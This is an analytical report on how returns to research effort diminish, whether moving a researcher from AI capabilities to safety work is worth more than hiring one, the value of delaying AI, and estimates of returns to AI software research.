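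A bell-shaped belief about D gives returns that follow an S-curve. Suppose D is most likely to be about 50,000 researcher-years, with a standard deviation of 10,000. At the outset, the researcher-year after the first 5,000 has about a 1 in 600 million chance of completing the job, and the one after the first 50,000 has a 1 in 25,000 chance. Uncertainty removes the cliff, but returns still increase throughout that range.

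So smoothing a threshold does not by itself make returns diminish, though it does when the threshold is an upper limit. Max Dalton and Cotton-Barratt consider this case in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017). Their example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which can carry out only so many bed-net distributions in a year. Donations beyond what those distributions require would be useless, but donors don't know where that limit is. The expected value of another dollar is its value below the limit multiplied by the chance that donations are still below it. That chance cannot rise as donations grow, so expected returns never increase, whatever donors believe about the limit. They decline smoothly if, as the article assumes, the uncertainty is smooth.

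According to the article, money keeps some value beyond the limit because a charity can save it for next year. Researchers can't save their time this way, but they can use a slack year to train others or build tools.

Smoothing fails when people know where the threshold is. Suppose an agreement on AI testing takes effect only when ten companies sign it. Winning over one more company is worth a great deal if nine have signed, but nothing if two have signed and only one more ever will. Smoothing also partly fails when people think the threshold is especially likely to be at one value, such as the amount of work a slow but sure method would take. And if a field is almost sure to fall far short of the threshold by its deadline, the expected curve is smooth but practically flat.

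### Does an extra person count for more in the smaller field?

People often infer from diminishing returns that she does. Whether there is an advantage, and how large it is, depends on the shape of the returns curve.

| Returns curve | Marginal return after a tenfold growth in total effort, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1 |
| Square root (p = 0.5) | 0.32 |
| Power law with p = 0.3 | 0.20 |
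| Logarithm | 0.10 |
| Ceiling, from k/10 to k | 0.41 |
| Ceiling, from k/2 to 5k | 0.01 |
| S-curve, from h/10 to h | 2.55 |
| S-curve, from h to 10h | 0.004 |

Suppose safety and capabilities follow the same curve, and safety has a tenth as much accumulated work as capabilities. An extra researcher-year in safety then achieves ten times as much as one in capabilities if the curve is logarithmic, about three times as much if it is a square root, and the same amount if it is a straight line. If both fields are on the lower part of an S-curve, where returns are still increasing, the extra year achieves less in safety than in capabilities.

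Even this comparison assumes that the two fields share a curve. Oesterheld points out that returns curves can differ in scale as well as in shape, so the resources already in a field don't by themselves determine the value of the next dollar. Suppose capabilities has ten times as many open problems as safety, with the same mix of difficulty and value. If it has also received ten times the work, spread the same way, each problem is at the same stage as its counterpart in safety, and the next researcher-year achieves as much in either field, however steeply returns diminish. *Against neglectedness* argues similarly that a problem that takes more work to solve has more sub-problems at each level of difficulty, so its easy ones last longer. It also argues that crowded fields are likely to be large in this sense, because a small problem with several people working on it is soon solved.

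It is hard to say how far this applies to AI. There seem to be very many ways to make a model more capable, but nobody has counted them, and there may be just as many ways for a model to go wrong.

Another objection is that, even if returns in both fields are logarithmic, the smaller field may have no advantage, because people don't choose fields at random. Suppose the marginal return in each field is b/z, where z is the amount of work in the field and b can differ between fields. If everyone choosing a field wants the same thing and knows the values of b, they will move to the field with the higher return until the returns are equal. If b is ten times as large in capabilities as in safety, they will stop when capabilities has ten times as much work, and an extra person will then do equally well in either field. If people are only partly informed, or only partly agree about what matters,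 the smaller field keeps part of its advantage.

80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good proxy only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. It thinks they often do, especially when they don't value the outcome. Someone who cares about an outcome ten times as much as the average person should expect working on it to have about ten times as much impact, measured by her own values.

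That probably applies to much of safety research, since companies hire capabilities researchers largely because better models earn money, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. But a company might also employ few safety researchers because it can't think of enough promising projects for them, in which case the gap in size overstates what another safety researcher would achieve.

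### 80,000 Hours and its critics

*Against neglectedness* also criticises the formula. Solvability depends on the percentage increase in resources, and when nobody has worked on a problem, any effort is an infinite percentage increase. The percentage also depends on what others have given. A donor who adds $100 to $100,000 raises the total by 0.1 per cent, while one who adds $200 to $1 million raises it by 0.02 per cent. In reply to a draft, 80,000 Hours said that solvability is an elasticity, and elasticities do behave like this. The reply seems adequate, since multiplying the factors cancels the percentages, and problems with no resources are rare.

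The essay's more serious complaint is that people treat diminishing returns as given when they should check for them in each field. It lists several reasons why returns might hold up or even rise:

- An established organisation can afford risky projects with a higher expected payoff.
- New technology keeps creating easy tasks.
- A field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone can tell which tasks are easy.
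- People often don't pick the best tasks first. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, only 4 appeared to focus on factory farming.

The point about groundwork seems especially relevant to safety, where later researchers may benefit from questions that earlier ones spent years learning to ask.

80,000 Hours says there are good theoretical and empirical arguments for diminishing returns, and that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". It says increasing returns might hold at very small scales, but are more likely within organisations than across whole problem areas. It is unsure whether returns increase even at small scales, because the first people to try a problem also find out whether it is worth working on.

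A field of many teams need not have an S-curve even if every team in it does. A team of two may be too small to work well, but once a team reaches an efficient size, newcomers can start another. The case for logarithmic returns in particular is less secure. Cotton-Barratt predicts them for fields made up of many disparate, one-off problems, including research, lobbying and industrial innovation. If safety is a single problem with a threshold, the curve depends on one's beliefs about D.

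The choice of curve affects 80,000 Hours' scores. Every two points on its scale stand for a factor of ten. A problem with 1,000 full-time staff scores 6 for neglectedness and one with 10,000 scores 4, which gives the smaller field a tenfold advantage. If returns grow with the square root of staff, the true advantage is only about threefold, or one point. The framework then gives the right total only if the larger field gets an extra point for solvability.

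In the comments on the essay, 80,000 Hours suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. An extra person then adds more effective resources when a field has plenty of money and few people, which would make a well-funded field attractive to join. But if returns are logarithmic, the amount of funding doesn't change how much progress an extra person adds, because the logarithm of that product is half the logarithm of funding plus half the logarithm of talent.

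The essay also argues that a few unusual people solve most problems, so personal fit can matter far more than diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already allows fit to make a difference of up to a hundredfold between causes. On either view, if a researcher would be ten times as productive in capabilities as in safety, a threefold advantage for the smaller field wouldn't make up for the output she would lose by moving to safety. 80,000 Hours later commented that such criticisms probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change but don't reverse their order.

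### Leverage instead of neglectedness

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) describes a measure that doesn't presuppose diminishing returns. It points out that a high neglectedness score intuitively favours extra work only if returns diminish. With linear returns, doubling 10,000 researcher-years achieves ten times as much as doubling 1,000, so solvability in 80,000 Hours' sense rises as people work on the problem, even though the work gets no easier.

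Write X₀ for the progress that counts as a full solution and z₀ for the total work it takes. Then:

```
marginal return = (X₀ / z₀) × leverage
leverage        = marginal return / (X₀ / z₀)
```

X₀/z₀ is the average progress per researcher-year over the whole problem, and leverage is the progress from the next researcher-year divided by that average. On a straight line, leverage is always 1. In the earlier example of a logarithmic curve, where a million researcher-years are always enough, leverage is about 109 after 1,000 researcher-years, 11 after 10,000 and 1.1 after 100,000. In the S-curve example, if 90 per cent counts as a solution, leverage is 0.65 for the field with 5,000 researcher-years and 1.7 for the field with 50,000, so high leverage doesn't imply that few people are at work.

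MacAskill and colleagues offer this as an alternative and call the older definitions perfectly sensible. *replace neglectedness* proposes dropping neglectedness altogether. It argues that if protesters always joined the smallest of several equally worthwhile protests, none would reach a critical mass. It also argues that reducing one existential risk makes reducing the others more valuable, since more future lives then depend on them. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, each with an even chance of destroying it. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 per cent, and then removing the other raises it from 50 to 100. So returns to effort can increase even if each risk takes the same work to remove.

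Leverage is a better guide than neglectedness to what an extra person would achieve, but it is much harder to measure. One can estimate neglectedness by counting the people working on a problem. Calculating leverage requires knowing the total work the problem will take and the current slope of the returns curve, and anyone who knew that slope would already know the marginal return.

### What data would tell the curves apart?

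The most useful data would show how much progress each researcher-year brought at different points in a field's history, measured in a unit fixed in advance. On a chart of marginal return against total work, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the line would be flat for linear returns, slope at −0.5 for square-root returns, and slope at −1 for logarithmic returns. A slope that stayed steeper than −1 would indicate a ceiling on total returns.

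The record would have to cover a lot of growth to distinguish these shapes. If total work only doubles, the marginal return falls to 0.71 of its earlier value for a square root, 0.62 for a power law with p = 0.3 and 0.50 for a logarithm, and errors in measuring progress could easily hide those differences. After a tenfold increase, the marginal returns for the power law and the logarithm differ by a factor of two, but a field whose total work grows at 25 per cent a year takes about ten years to grow that much. Other things change in ten years, so comparing sub-fields that grew at different rates would help.

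An S-curve is hard to identify early because its lower part looks the same whether the ceiling is near or far. Evidence of rising returns would show that the field was still in its growth phase, but not how long that phase would last.

The history of a single problem is almost useless for estimating a threshold, because measured progress is zero until the end. An estimate would need data on how much work went into many comparable problems, including ones that people tried and never solved. A sample of only solved problems would make the typical threshold look too low.

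## Is moving a researcher worth more than adding one?

Gathering the records that would identify the right returns curve may take years, but a safety team doesn't have to wait for them to choose between a capabilities researcher and an equally good biologist for a vacancy. The choice depends on how much the researcher's departure from capabilities is worth compared with the hire itself.

### Safety work done before a deadline

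A departure and a hire are hard to compare directly because they happen in different fields. But both affect how much safety work people finish before a dangerous capability arrives, since the hire adds labour and the departure adds time. The model below, which is this reference's own illustration and not a published estimate, uses that as the common unit:

```
S = n_s^λ × T          T = K n_c^(−δ)
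```

S is the safety work done between now and the arrival of the dangerous capability, T is the number of years until then, and K stands for everything else that affects the date, such as the supply of chips. As before, λ is the crowding exponent in safety and δ is the delay elasticity. For simplicity, both headcounts stay constant until the capability arrives. Taking logarithms gives:

```
ln S = ln K + λ ln n_s − δ ln n_c

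adding one person to safety             raises ln S by  λ/n_s
removing one person from capabilities   raises ln S by  δ/n_c
moving one person                       raises ln S by  λ/n_s + δ/n_c

moving / adding = 1 + (δ/λ)(n_s/n_c)
```

Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, with λ at 0.5 and δ at 0.3. Both exponents are placeholders. Adding one safety researcher raises S by 0.05 per cent, removing one capabilities researcher raises it by 0.003 per cent, and moving one from capabilities to safety raises it by 0.053 per cent. Moving a researcher is therefore worth 1.06 times as much as adding one.

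A worked example shows the same result. Suppose the capability is ten years away and the safety field has 1,000 researchers, so it has 10,000 researcher-years of work ahead of it. A new hire who stays for the decade adds ten more, but because of crowding, she raises the field's output by only as much as five average researcher-years would. If one capabilities researcher leaves for the decade, the capability arrives about 2.6 hours later. Across 1,000 safety researchers, that delay adds up to 0.3 of a researcher-year, compared with five from the hire.

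An advantage of 6 per cent is smaller than the usual differences between candidates. If the biologist would be 10 per cent better at safety work, the team should choose her. It should also choose biologists if the same recruiting budget would bring in ten of them for every nine capabilities researchers. But the calculation treats all capabilities researchers as average. If one of them does as much to bring the capability closer as 17 of her colleagues, her leaving capabilities work is worth as much as hiring an average safety researcher.

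Moving 1,000 people from capabilities to safety raises S by about 46 per cent. Adding 1,000 people to safety from outside raises it by 41 per cent, and removing 1,000 from capabilities raises it by 3 per cent, which corresponds to a delay of about four months in ten years.

| Case | n_s | n_c | λ | δ | Moving ÷ adding | Departures worth one addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.06 | 17 |
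| Technical safety staff only | 600 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.04 | 28 |
| Narrower count of capabilities | 1,100 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.13 | 7.6 |
| No crowding in safety | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 33 |
| Heavy crowding in safety | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.12 | 8.3 |
| Researchers hardly affect the date | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 50 |
| Waiting time inversely proportional to researchers | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.20 | 5 |
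| Small capabilities field, heavy crowding, high δ | 1,100 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.88 | 1.1 |

A departure is nearly as valuable as an addition only in the last row, which combines three favourable assumptions. Heavy crowding in safety raises the factor because it halves the value of the hire and leaves the value of the departure unchanged. Moving someone then looks better relative to adding someone, but both achieve less.

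### Why the returns curve drops out

The factor doesn't depend on how safety work reduces risk. Let f(S) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where f is any smooth function that rises with S. Then:

```
value of adding = f′(S) × S × λ/n_s
value of moving = f′(S) × S × (λ/n_s + δ/n_c)
```

The slope f′(S) appears in both lines and cancels in the ratio, so the factor is 1.06 whether f is a logarithm, a square root or an S-curve. It is also 1.06 if past safety work counts towards the total, because the total still rises with S.

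The curve does determine how much either choice is worth. Suppose returns are logarithmic and each doubling of S lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. Adding one researcher lowers the risk by 0.0036 percentage points, or about 1 in 28,000, and moving one lowers it by 0.0038 points. If each doubling lowered the risk by only half a point, both figures would be a tenth as large.

With large groups, the size of the advantage does depend on how the benefit varies with S. For the block of 1,000, moving is worth 1.11 times as much as adding if the benefit is proportional to S, and 1.09 times as much if it is logarithmic. If success required exactly 43 per cent more safety work than the field would otherwise do, moving the block would be enough but adding it would not. Adding is never worth more than moving in this model, because moving always produces the larger S.

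### Percentages or absolute amounts?

The worked example favours the hire mainly because it compares each change with the size of its field, and not everyone accepts that comparison. In an Effective Altruism Forum debate about slowing AI down, one participant argued that a given change in effort matters much more in safety because AI research is orders of magnitude larger than safety research. Another replied that the size of AI research might be a reason to slow it, because a small change in its norms would affect an enormous amount of work. If the same effort could either raise safety spending from $1 million to $10 million or cut AI research from $10 billion to $9.9 billion, the cut might be the better choice, because it involves $100 million, about 11 times the $9 million that safety would gain.

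In the model, the increase in safety spending raises S far more than the cut to AI research does. If the number of researchers is proportional to spending, and the exponents are again 0.5 and 0.3, the tenfold increase multiplies S by 3.2 and the 1 per cent cut multiplies it by 1.003. AI research would have to shrink by 98 per cent to match the effect of the extra $9 million, or by 68 per cent if δ were 1.

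Absolute amounts would be the right measure if the outcome depended on the gap between the two fields' output and a dollar always bought the same output in both. That is hard to believe when one field is 10,000 times the size of the other. Someone in the debate also objected that returns to research diminish, and the reply was that some problems have thresholds. A threshold in safety research would change f, which doesn't affect the comparison, but a threshold in capabilities research could affect it by changing δ.

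A similar dispute followed *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), a post that urged more safety researchers to work on delaying dangerous AI. One commenter, Linch, was torn. Linch reasoned that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on advancing capabilities, which naively made buying time 100 times less efficient. By that reasoning, a researcher would have to be 100 times better at buying time than at technical research to justify the switch.

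Someone answered that the number of people in capabilities cancels out. An average member of a field of 300 does 0.3 per cent of its work, so she breaks even if she lengthens the time available by 0.3 per cent, or about 12 days in ten years. On this view, delay becomes more valuable as the safety field grows, because more people use the extra days.

Both calculations can be right. She has to achieve a 12-day delay, and Linch's ratio shows how hard that is if she does it by reducing the number of capabilities researchers. With δ at 1, 100 of the 30,000 would have to leave. She might achieve the same delay more easily without anyone resigning, for example by designing a test that leads a company to hold back a dangerous model.

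The value of persuading capabilities researchers also depends heavily on what they do next. In the worked example, a safety researcher who gives up her own research to talk to them has to get 17 to leave AI altogether to make up for the lost research. If they join a safety team instead, one is more than enough. Recruiting one biologist to a safety team would also more than make up for it, so the case for recruiting is much stronger than the case for persuading people to quit.

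### Judging work by its ratio of safety to capabilities

Some projects advance both fields, so a researcher who moves to safety may still bring the deadline closer. One rule of thumb is to do or publish such work if it yields more safety progress per unit of capabilities progress than the research everyone else will do.

The rule follows from a simple race. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once the world has produced C units of capabilities research, and things go well if it has produced A units of safety research by then. Everyone else produces r units of safety for each unit of capabilities. A project that yields a units of safety and c units of capabilities leaves the rest of the world C − c units to produce, so:

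```
safety work by the deadline = a + r (C − c) = r C + (a − r c)
```

The project helps if a is greater than rc. With r at 0.1, a project that yields 1 unit of safety and 5 of capabilities leaves the world half a unit better off, while one that yields 1 and 20 leaves it one unit worse off.

This is a low bar because much research, including most work on chips, contributes to capabilities and hardly at all to safety. One commenter concluded that almost any work with some alignment in it would pass. Another replied that beating the average is not enough to survive, which is also true, because a project can improve the total by half a unit and still leave it thousands of units short of A.

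The rule holds only under fairly strict conditions. Progress has to be additive, so that one safety result can make up for the lack of another. This might be true if the field faces many obstacles that people can overcome independently, but not if a result is useless until somebody solves a different problem. The project also has to be small, and people have to be uncertain about A and C, because otherwise they would already know whether the project could change the outcome.

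They also need a good estimate of r for future research. If they know A and C but not r, they should compare a/c with A/C instead, because the project can change the outcome only if r turns out to be close to A/C. Suppose the world needs 0.3 units of safety for each unit of capabilities. The project that yields 1 unit of safety and 5 of capabilities has a ratio of 0.2, so it passes against the 0.1 that others produce but not against the 0.3 that success requires.

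A researcher with a series of results should include her own future work in the average she compares each paper with. Suppose most of her papers are far better than the world's average, but this year's is only slightly better. Publishing it brings the deadline forward, which may leave her no time for a later paper that would have helped more. If the world's research is on course for failure but progress is erratic, even average work does harm, because it leaves less time for a lucky breakthrough.

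A researcher who gives up capabilities work for pure safety work passes any version of the test, because a rises while c falls. Her new work may also have by-products for capabilities. In the model's worked example, an average hire's safety work does net harm only if its by-products speed up capabilities as much as roughly 17 average capabilities researchers would.

### How much extra time is worth

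Assuming constant headcounts probably understates the value of delay. A delay adds time at the end, when a growing field is at its largest. If safety grows at 25 per cent a year for ten years, it ends with about 9,300 people. An extra month then adds about 1.4 per cent to S, compared with 0.8 per cent if the field had stayed at 1,000. If capabilities grows at the same rate, and each change is a fixed percentage of its field, the factor rises from 1.06 to 1.10.

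Human researchers may be doing only a small part of the work by then. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that time would matter even if AI systems did most or all of the safety research. He thinks automating that research is important because human researchers are too scarce and slow. But AI systems can't solve the problem either if the next, more dangerous generation arrives before they finish.

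The model supports him on this. Suppose AI systems add so much labour that both fields are effectively a hundred times larger, and that AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour. One more person in safety then raises S by only a hundredth as much as before, and one fewer in capabilities also has a hundredth of the effect. The factor for moving is still 1.06, but neither moving a researcher nor adding one achieves much. A one-year pause still adds 10 per cent to S if the capability was ten years away. Automation therefore weakens the case for moving or hiring individuals much more than the case for slowing the whole field.

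If automation reaches one field first, it can change whether a departure from capabilities or a hire in safety is worth more. If safety labour alone increases a hundredfold, the factor rises to 7, because one more person adds almost nothing to the total, while each hour of delay gives all of that labour another hour. If capabilities labour alone increases a hundredfold, the factor falls to 1.0006.

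Carlsmith thinks serious work on making AI safe is worthwhile with or without restraint, and he doesn't conclude that people should abandon technical research to campaign for delay. He thinks restraint may last only a few years, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the computation a rogue developer would need. In the model, the value of research and the value of delay also depend on each other, because S is a product, so an extra year doesn't help safety research if no person or machine is doing any.

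### Other benefits and costs of delay

So far a delay has counted only as time for safety work. If it also has other effects, good or bad, the factor becomes:

```
moving / adding = 1 + m (δ/λ)(n_s/n_c)
```

Here m is the total value of a short delay divided by its value as time for safety work. With the worked example's numbers, m must be about 17 for one researcher leaving capabilities to be worth as much as one joining safety. If delay does more harm than good, m is negative, and moving a researcher is worth less than adding one.

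Carlsmith mentions several benefits that would raise m. Governments and companies would have longer to prepare for biological attacks, AI-powered authoritarianism and the disruption of ordinary life, and people might improve how they make collective decisions. Together, these benefits seem unlikely to be worth 16 times as much as the extra safety work, unless one thinks the safety work is worth very little. Someone who expects the safety work to fail and hopes only that something unforeseen will turn up should have a very high m, so it makes sense for them to value departures above hires.

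The main drawback of delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is that people stay exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Carlsmith notes that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which danger one counts. He thinks each of the first few years of delay would quite easily do that, while researchers were making the easiest discoveries, but that this might not continue for decades.

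It is less easy in the earlier logarithmic example, where each doubling of S cuts the risk by 5 points. With ten years to go, a short delay cuts the risk by about 0.72 points per year of delay. This rate is far above 0.1, so for someone who cares about humanity's long-term survival, m is 0.86 and moving a researcher is worth 1.05 times as much as adding one. The rate is slightly below 0.75, so for someone who cares only about the deaths of people now alive, the two choices are about equal.

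In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive today and reaches conclusions much less favourable to delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom uses an annual risk of death of 2.5 per cent, assuming people have 40 years left on average. Putting that rate into the logarithmic example, with the other inputs unchanged, gives an m of about −2.5, which makes moving a researcher worth 0.85 times as much as adding one.

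Carlsmith thinks the 2.5 per cent is too high, and he considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission. The second disagreement matters more. Even at Bostrom's death rate, a departure does much less harm than a hire does good, so moving a researcher is still clearly better than doing nothing. But anyone who accepts that rate should prefer to hire the biologist.

The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Bostrom says that for many parameter settings, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment (abstract of his paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). A capabilities researcher who leaves now slows the first stage, which this strategy would speed up, and does nothing to bring about the pause.

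There are other reasons to doubt that delay is good. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) counts moving effort from dangerous AI research to other work as one way of slowing AI, and she thinks slowing AI deserves far more attention than it had received. She also lists arguments people have given her against it. Progress may be smoother if it happens sooner, or slower work today may lead to faster work later. Safety research may be most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, in which case an early delay achieves little. Grace disputes many of the arguments on her list.

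Someone who is merely unsure whether slowing AI is good can discount the value of delay. A participant in the forum debate on the subject argued that if the odds are 60 to 40 that slower is better, and the stakes are equal in both directions, the expected benefit is only a fifth of what it would be with certainty. That discount lowers the factor in the worked example from 1.06 to 1.01.

Competition between companies is a different problem, because the model has a single arrival date and doesn't distinguish between developers. If a researcher leaves the most careful developer, the date may hardly change while a reckless rival becomes more likely to build the system first. Grace explored this trade-off in a spreadsheet with two players who divide their effort between safety and capabilities, where part of each player's safety work also benefits the other. In one case, the rival puts everything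 into capabilities, so a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of being first. Safety is still that player's best choice, because it gets the rival half way to a safe system, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Other plausible numbers lead to a different best choice, so the risk of helping a rival isn't enough to determine whether a move is worthwhile.

### No stopping point

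Taken literally, the model implies that every capabilities researcher should move into safety. T grows without limit as n_c approaches zero, and each departure from capabilities is worth more than the one before. If the two fields have 11,000 people between them, a departure from capabilities becomes worth more than an addition to safety once more than 6,875 of them work in safety.

This happens because the model treats capabilities research only as a source of danger. It leaves out new medicines, a lower risk of other catastrophes, and better models that safety researchers could study and use. It also keeps δ at 0.3 however small the field becomes, although emptying a few laboratories can't postpone a capability forever if chips keep improving and other people can do the work. The factor of 1.06 therefore applies only to small changes from today's numbers of researchers. To work out how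 many people should be in each field, a model has to include the benefits of capabilities research.

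## How fast do returns diminish in capabilities research?

The worked example used 0.3 as a placeholder for the delay elasticity, δ. Estimating δ requires knowing how capabilities progress responds to research effort and how much of that effort comes from people, since AI companies also spend heavily on computing power.

### The idea production function

Economists who study growth often use a rule that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting it to data. In this report's symbols it reads:

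```
growth rate of A = θ × R^λ_c × A^(−β)
```

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means software efficiency, so A doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation. R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ_c measures crowding, as before, and β measures depletion. If λ_c and β both equal 1, a field whose software has become twice as efficient needs twice as many researchers to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

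Adding up the progress over time gives:

```
A^β = A₀^β + β θ × (sum of R^λ_c over all the time since the start)
```

Without crowding, and once A is far above its starting level, A grows in proportion to total effort raised to the power 1/β. Returns therefore follow a power law if output means efficiency itself, and are logarithmic if output means the number of times efficiency has doubled.

The ratio λ_c/β is called the returns to research effort, r. (This is not the r used earlier for the race between safety and capabilities.) When effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. If r is 0.5 and effort grows by 20 per cent a year, efficiency eventually grows by 10 per cent a year. Equivalently, each doubling of total effort produces r doublings of efficiency.

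### What happens when r is above 1

The threshold r = 1 matters only once AI systems do the research, because better software then increases the supply of researchers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI system writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of chips, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the first three doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is 0.63 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

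Real software would hit physical limits long before that. But progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that if efficiency was doubling every month when AI took over the research, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, even with an r of 0.7.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimate, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, covers the whole American economy. The paper measures technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. It measures research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. From 1948 to 2014 productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27. The paper's own central estimate, which assumes no crowding, is 0.32.

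Software seems to give much higher returns. Epoch AI divided progress in several kinds of software by growth in the number of people working on them, using statistical models that allow for random fluctuations. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Forethought reports that Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4.

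Two papers use more recent growth rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency growth and divides the result by staff growth at leading AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes both software efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, so its r is 1.

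| What improved | Central r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, refitted | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
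| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | – | Forethought |
| AI software, pooled | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| AI software, recent growth rates | 1 | – | Cunningham and colleagues |

Forethought concludes that r for AI software is probably above 1. It adds that efficiency figures leave out new capabilities, such as following instructions, which it considers more important than doing old tasks with less compute. Counting these capabilities would raise r. However, its image recognition evidence is about the compute needed to train a system, while its toy model depends on the compute needed to run one.

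### Why the estimates are fragile

Each estimate of r is a ratio of two growth rates, and both are hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues ask whether effort on chess programs should be measured by the few people who work on the best programs or by everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the first group can grow much faster than the second, so counting only the first gives a lower estimate of r.

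Tadepalli's figures show how much r for AI depends on what counts as research effort. In his pooled estimate, software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of staff at the leading companies grows 2.4-fold, so r, the ratio of the logarithms, is 1.07. He also mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year, and using that figure instead would give an r of 4.4. If computing power for experiments also counts as research effort, r falls to 0.8.

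The numerator is even less certain. For one of his four sources, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Efficiency had risen almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Using only the factor of 2.6 would give an r of 0.1. This probably underestimates what researchers can achieve, since they had little reason to look for methods that suit small models while computing power was growing so quickly. But the finding suggests that some of the progress credited to researchers would not have happened without more chips.

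Long data series don't solve the problem either. In the American productivity data, technology and the number of researchers both rise so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. *Estimating Idea Production* calculates that, for separating crowding from depletion, this makes 67 years of data equivalent to about three independent observations. The best fit has λ_c at 1.33 and β at 5.4, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5. The survey can't rule out a λ_c of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference to productivity. It concludes that the belief that the number does make a difference must rest on other grounds.

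Older studies suggest heavy crowding. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of the exponent on research labour from 0.1 to 0.85, mostly below 0.5. Several of these estimates are based on patent counts, and companies file patents for legal as well as scientific reasons. None of the estimates concerns AI.

### People and computing power

A capabilities researcher who leaves takes her labour with her, but her employer keeps the chips. How much research effort falls therefore depends on how the two combine. Economists often assume a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

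```
R = [a L^ρ + (1 − a) E^ρ]^(1/ρ)        where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ
```

L is the number of researchers, E is the computing power they use for experiments, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. If σ is 0, researchers and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses. If σ is large, a company short of researchers can make up for most of the shortage with more chips.

Labour's share, s, is the percentage by which R falls when the number of researchers falls by one per cent:

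```
s = a L^ρ / [a L^ρ + (1 − a) E^ρ]
```

One researcher in a field of 10,000 therefore accounts for s × 0.01 per cent of its effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, labour's share in this sense equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a rough guess that 10 per cent more people would speed up progress by 3 per cent, which implies a similar share.

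With s at one third and the amount of computing power fixed, effort falls by these percentages:

| σ | 10% fewer researchers | 50% fewer | 90% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.61 | 3.5% | 23% | 69% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 21% | 54% |
| 2.58 | 3.4% | 18% | 38% |

σ hardly matters for small cuts unless it is almost zero. The first row applies to a company whose researchers and chips are in exact balance. If a company with σ at 0 had more researchers than its chips could support, losing a few would not slow its research.

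For one researcher, σ matters mainly because it determines how her share of the field's effort changes as the supply of chips grows. Suppose computing power per researcher rises tenfold. If σ is 0.61, labour becomes the bottleneck and its share rises from 33 to 69 per cent, which roughly doubles each researcher's share. If σ is 2.58, labour's share falls to 11 per cent. At recent growth rates, with chips increasing 3.3-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold, computing power per researcher would take about seven years to rise tenfold.

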